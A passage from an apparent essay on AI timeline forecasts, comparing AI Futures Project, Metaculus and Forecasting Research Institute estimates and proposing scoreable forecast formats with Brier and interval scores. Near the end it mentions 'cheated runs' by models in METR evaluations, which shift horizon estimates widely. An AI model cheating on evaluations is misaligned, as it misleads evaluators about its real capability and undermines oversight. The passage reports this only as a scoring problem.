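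Forecasts of dates have moved even more. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the forecasters' own views had shifted more gradually.) Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. In November, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median for an AI that can replace human researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

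Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but one whose median can move three years in three months should have given early dates a substantial probability beforehand. Revisions also shouldn't be predictable. If a forecaster keeps moving a date earlier, they are probably reacting too slowly. Zvi makes this criticism of the November changes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought many people should have made them months before, because the AI companies had been describing the same speed-up.

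For a two-year projection of time horizons, an 80% range of three doublings either way seems more reasonable than the simulation's 2.3. With a median of 250 hours, the range runs from about 30 to 2,000 hours instead of 50 to 1,200. Three doublings is a judgment, but it allows for errors like those of 2025 and 2026 without assuming that forecasts will all be too low again. METR's 2.7-doubling miss doesn't justify a much wider range, since much of it came from using a long-run rate when newer models were already improving faster.

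### What forecasters expect now

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, late 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
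| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's estimates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from its users, about 1,800 on the earlier date and 1,900 on the later one. The institute's figures are from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

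Timing explains some of the spread. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the Metaculus dates are from July, so neither reflects METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say that report influenced them more than any other source.

#### Different events

Lifland and colleagues use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Such a system could still be bad at law or sales. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would be enough to delay AGI.

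The institute's median also leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the probability by then is about 40%, so these experts think AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Metaculus forecasts for general AI can depend heavily on the definition, even though many of the same people may be answering each question. The question about the first general AI system requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The "weakly general" question doesn't require this, and its forecast date is four years earlier. A forecaster could consistently expect excellent AI researchers in 2027 and slow progress in robotics.

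These definitions explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That is close to the institute's definition of AGI, so the two groups do disagree about the pace of progress.

#### Feedback

Forecasters also disagree about how far AI will speed up its own improvement. Lifland and colleagues compared several forecasting methods, one of which assumes that "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, keeps improving at its recent rate. That method projects a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.

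Another method uses the group's existing model, which simulates the feedback from better AI to faster research. The group kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, the figure they inferred from METR's report. The median date in those histories is February 2027. The median is later when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because the growth in many of the fastest histories doesn't fit that figure.

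Adding feedback therefore brings the date forward by five to seven months, partly because the model's estimate of present-day research taste is higher. Even a forecaster who expects no further acceleration would get a date in 2027 from the simpler method. To get a date in the 2030s, they would have to doubt the recent pace or doubt that it will carry over to research taste.

The pace is open to some doubt. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that growth on Anthropic's index had risen from about 15 points a year to about 29, but other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR also wrote "we guess" when it attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. It said a true speed-up as low as 1.3 times wouldn't surprise it. If AI's share were still 80% in that case, AI would be speeding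 up progress by only about 1.2 times. Filtering the model for 1.7 treats a very uncertain estimate as if it were an observation.

The other methods point to similar dates, but they use much of the same evidence. Extrapolating from the productivity gains that staff at AI companies report gives a date of mid-2028. Extrapolating from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's separate extrapolation of the company's internal data, which puts near-full automation at about the same time. If Anthropic's data overstate AI's contribution, most of these forecasts are too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think any errors are unlikely to change the main conclusions.

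Zvi disagrees with them much less than it seems. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Forecasters at 45% and 55% have almost the same view of the evidence, even though only the second can call the event likely.

#### From tests to work

Sceptics mostly doubt that test results carry over to research. For example, a superhuman AI researcher would have to design good AI tests, and none of the models in METR's November update managed that. The result covers only public models and one kind of task, so it can't rule out such a system in 2027. But it makes a straight-line projection of research taste hard to trust, because a forecaster can't measure how fast a skill is improving from a task on which every attempt fails.

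Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected AGI to take about a decade. Asked about the bottlenecks on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted by FutureSearch). Agents have improved a great deal since then, but in October 2026 their unaided success rate at OpenAI was still only 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam estimates that the horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long for real work at 80% success. Correcting a hundredfold error would take fewer than seven doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that would delay the scenario by about two years and four months, or longer if horizons grow more slowly in real work. The institute's experts may be making a similar allowance, but their median date alone doesn't separate the effect of doubts about real work from that of the demanding definition.

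### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if people with opposite views would agree afterwards on whether it came true. A forecast of the superhuman AI researcher fails this test because outsiders can't observe whether a company would rather fire its staff. A forecaster could instead predict that OpenAI will report an unaided success rate of at least 80% on four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027, using the same method as in November 2026. This claim is narrower, but anyone can check it if OpenAI keeps publishing the figure.

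The forecast also needs a probability. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. She scores 0.81 if that happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

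A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If an event's true probability is 55%, a forecaster who says 55% will beat one who says 45% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score, while their scores on any single question will differ by 0.1 in one direction or the other. The better forecaster's lead would be clearly larger than chance only after about 400 independent questions. What happens by the end of 2027 therefore can't settle the disagreement between Zvi and the AI Futures Project, but it could provide strong evidence about anyone who put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher at 2% or 98%.

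A score for a range should penalise both missing the outcome and being too wide. The interval score does this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for a miss, which for a 60% range is five times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end. If the horizon reaches 76 hours at the end of 2026, Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours will score about 6.0, measured in doublings (1.4 for its width and 4.6 for the miss). A range of 5 to 500 hours would include the outcome but score 6.6, which is worse. The range of 24 to 83 hours would score 1.8.

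A forecast about time horizons should specify the task suite and the date of the published data that will decide it, so that later corrections don't change the result. Suppose someone had predicted a three-hour horizon by the end of August 2025. GPT-5 fell short of that by more than 40 minutes on METR's first task suite but exceeded it by more than half an hour on TH1.1. The forecast should also specify whether unreleased models count, since Anthropic alone had three in November.

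The rule for counting cheated runs can matter even more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on the rule. The lowest is less than half of Cotra's 24-hour median, and the highest is far above her 80th percentile. Unless the rule is set in advance, people could use the same model as evidence that her forecast was too high or too low.

Forecasters also need a rule for saturation. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but the interval started at 8.5 hours. A forecaster could require the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold whenever METR calls an estimate unreliable. By that rule, Mythos Preview would not have counted as a 16-hour model. The rule favours low forecasts, so forecasters have to account for it when choosing a probability.

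A complete forecast might read: "By 31 March 2028, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours on TH2 for a model that was publicly available by 31 December 2027. Cheated runs count as failures. If METR calls the estimate unreliable, the lower end of its interval must be at least 167 hours. The forecast is void if METR publishes no TH2 estimate for a frontier model released in the second half of 2027. The probability is 70%."

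If the recent trend continues, the horizon would be about 500 hours at the end of 2027, or 1.6 doublings above the 167-hour threshold. The wider range suggested earlier gives about a 75% chance of passing the threshold, but the rules on cheating and saturation are reasons to go a little lower. If METR's best qualifying estimate is 150 hours, the forecast scores 0.49, even though 150 hours would be nearly four times the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra.
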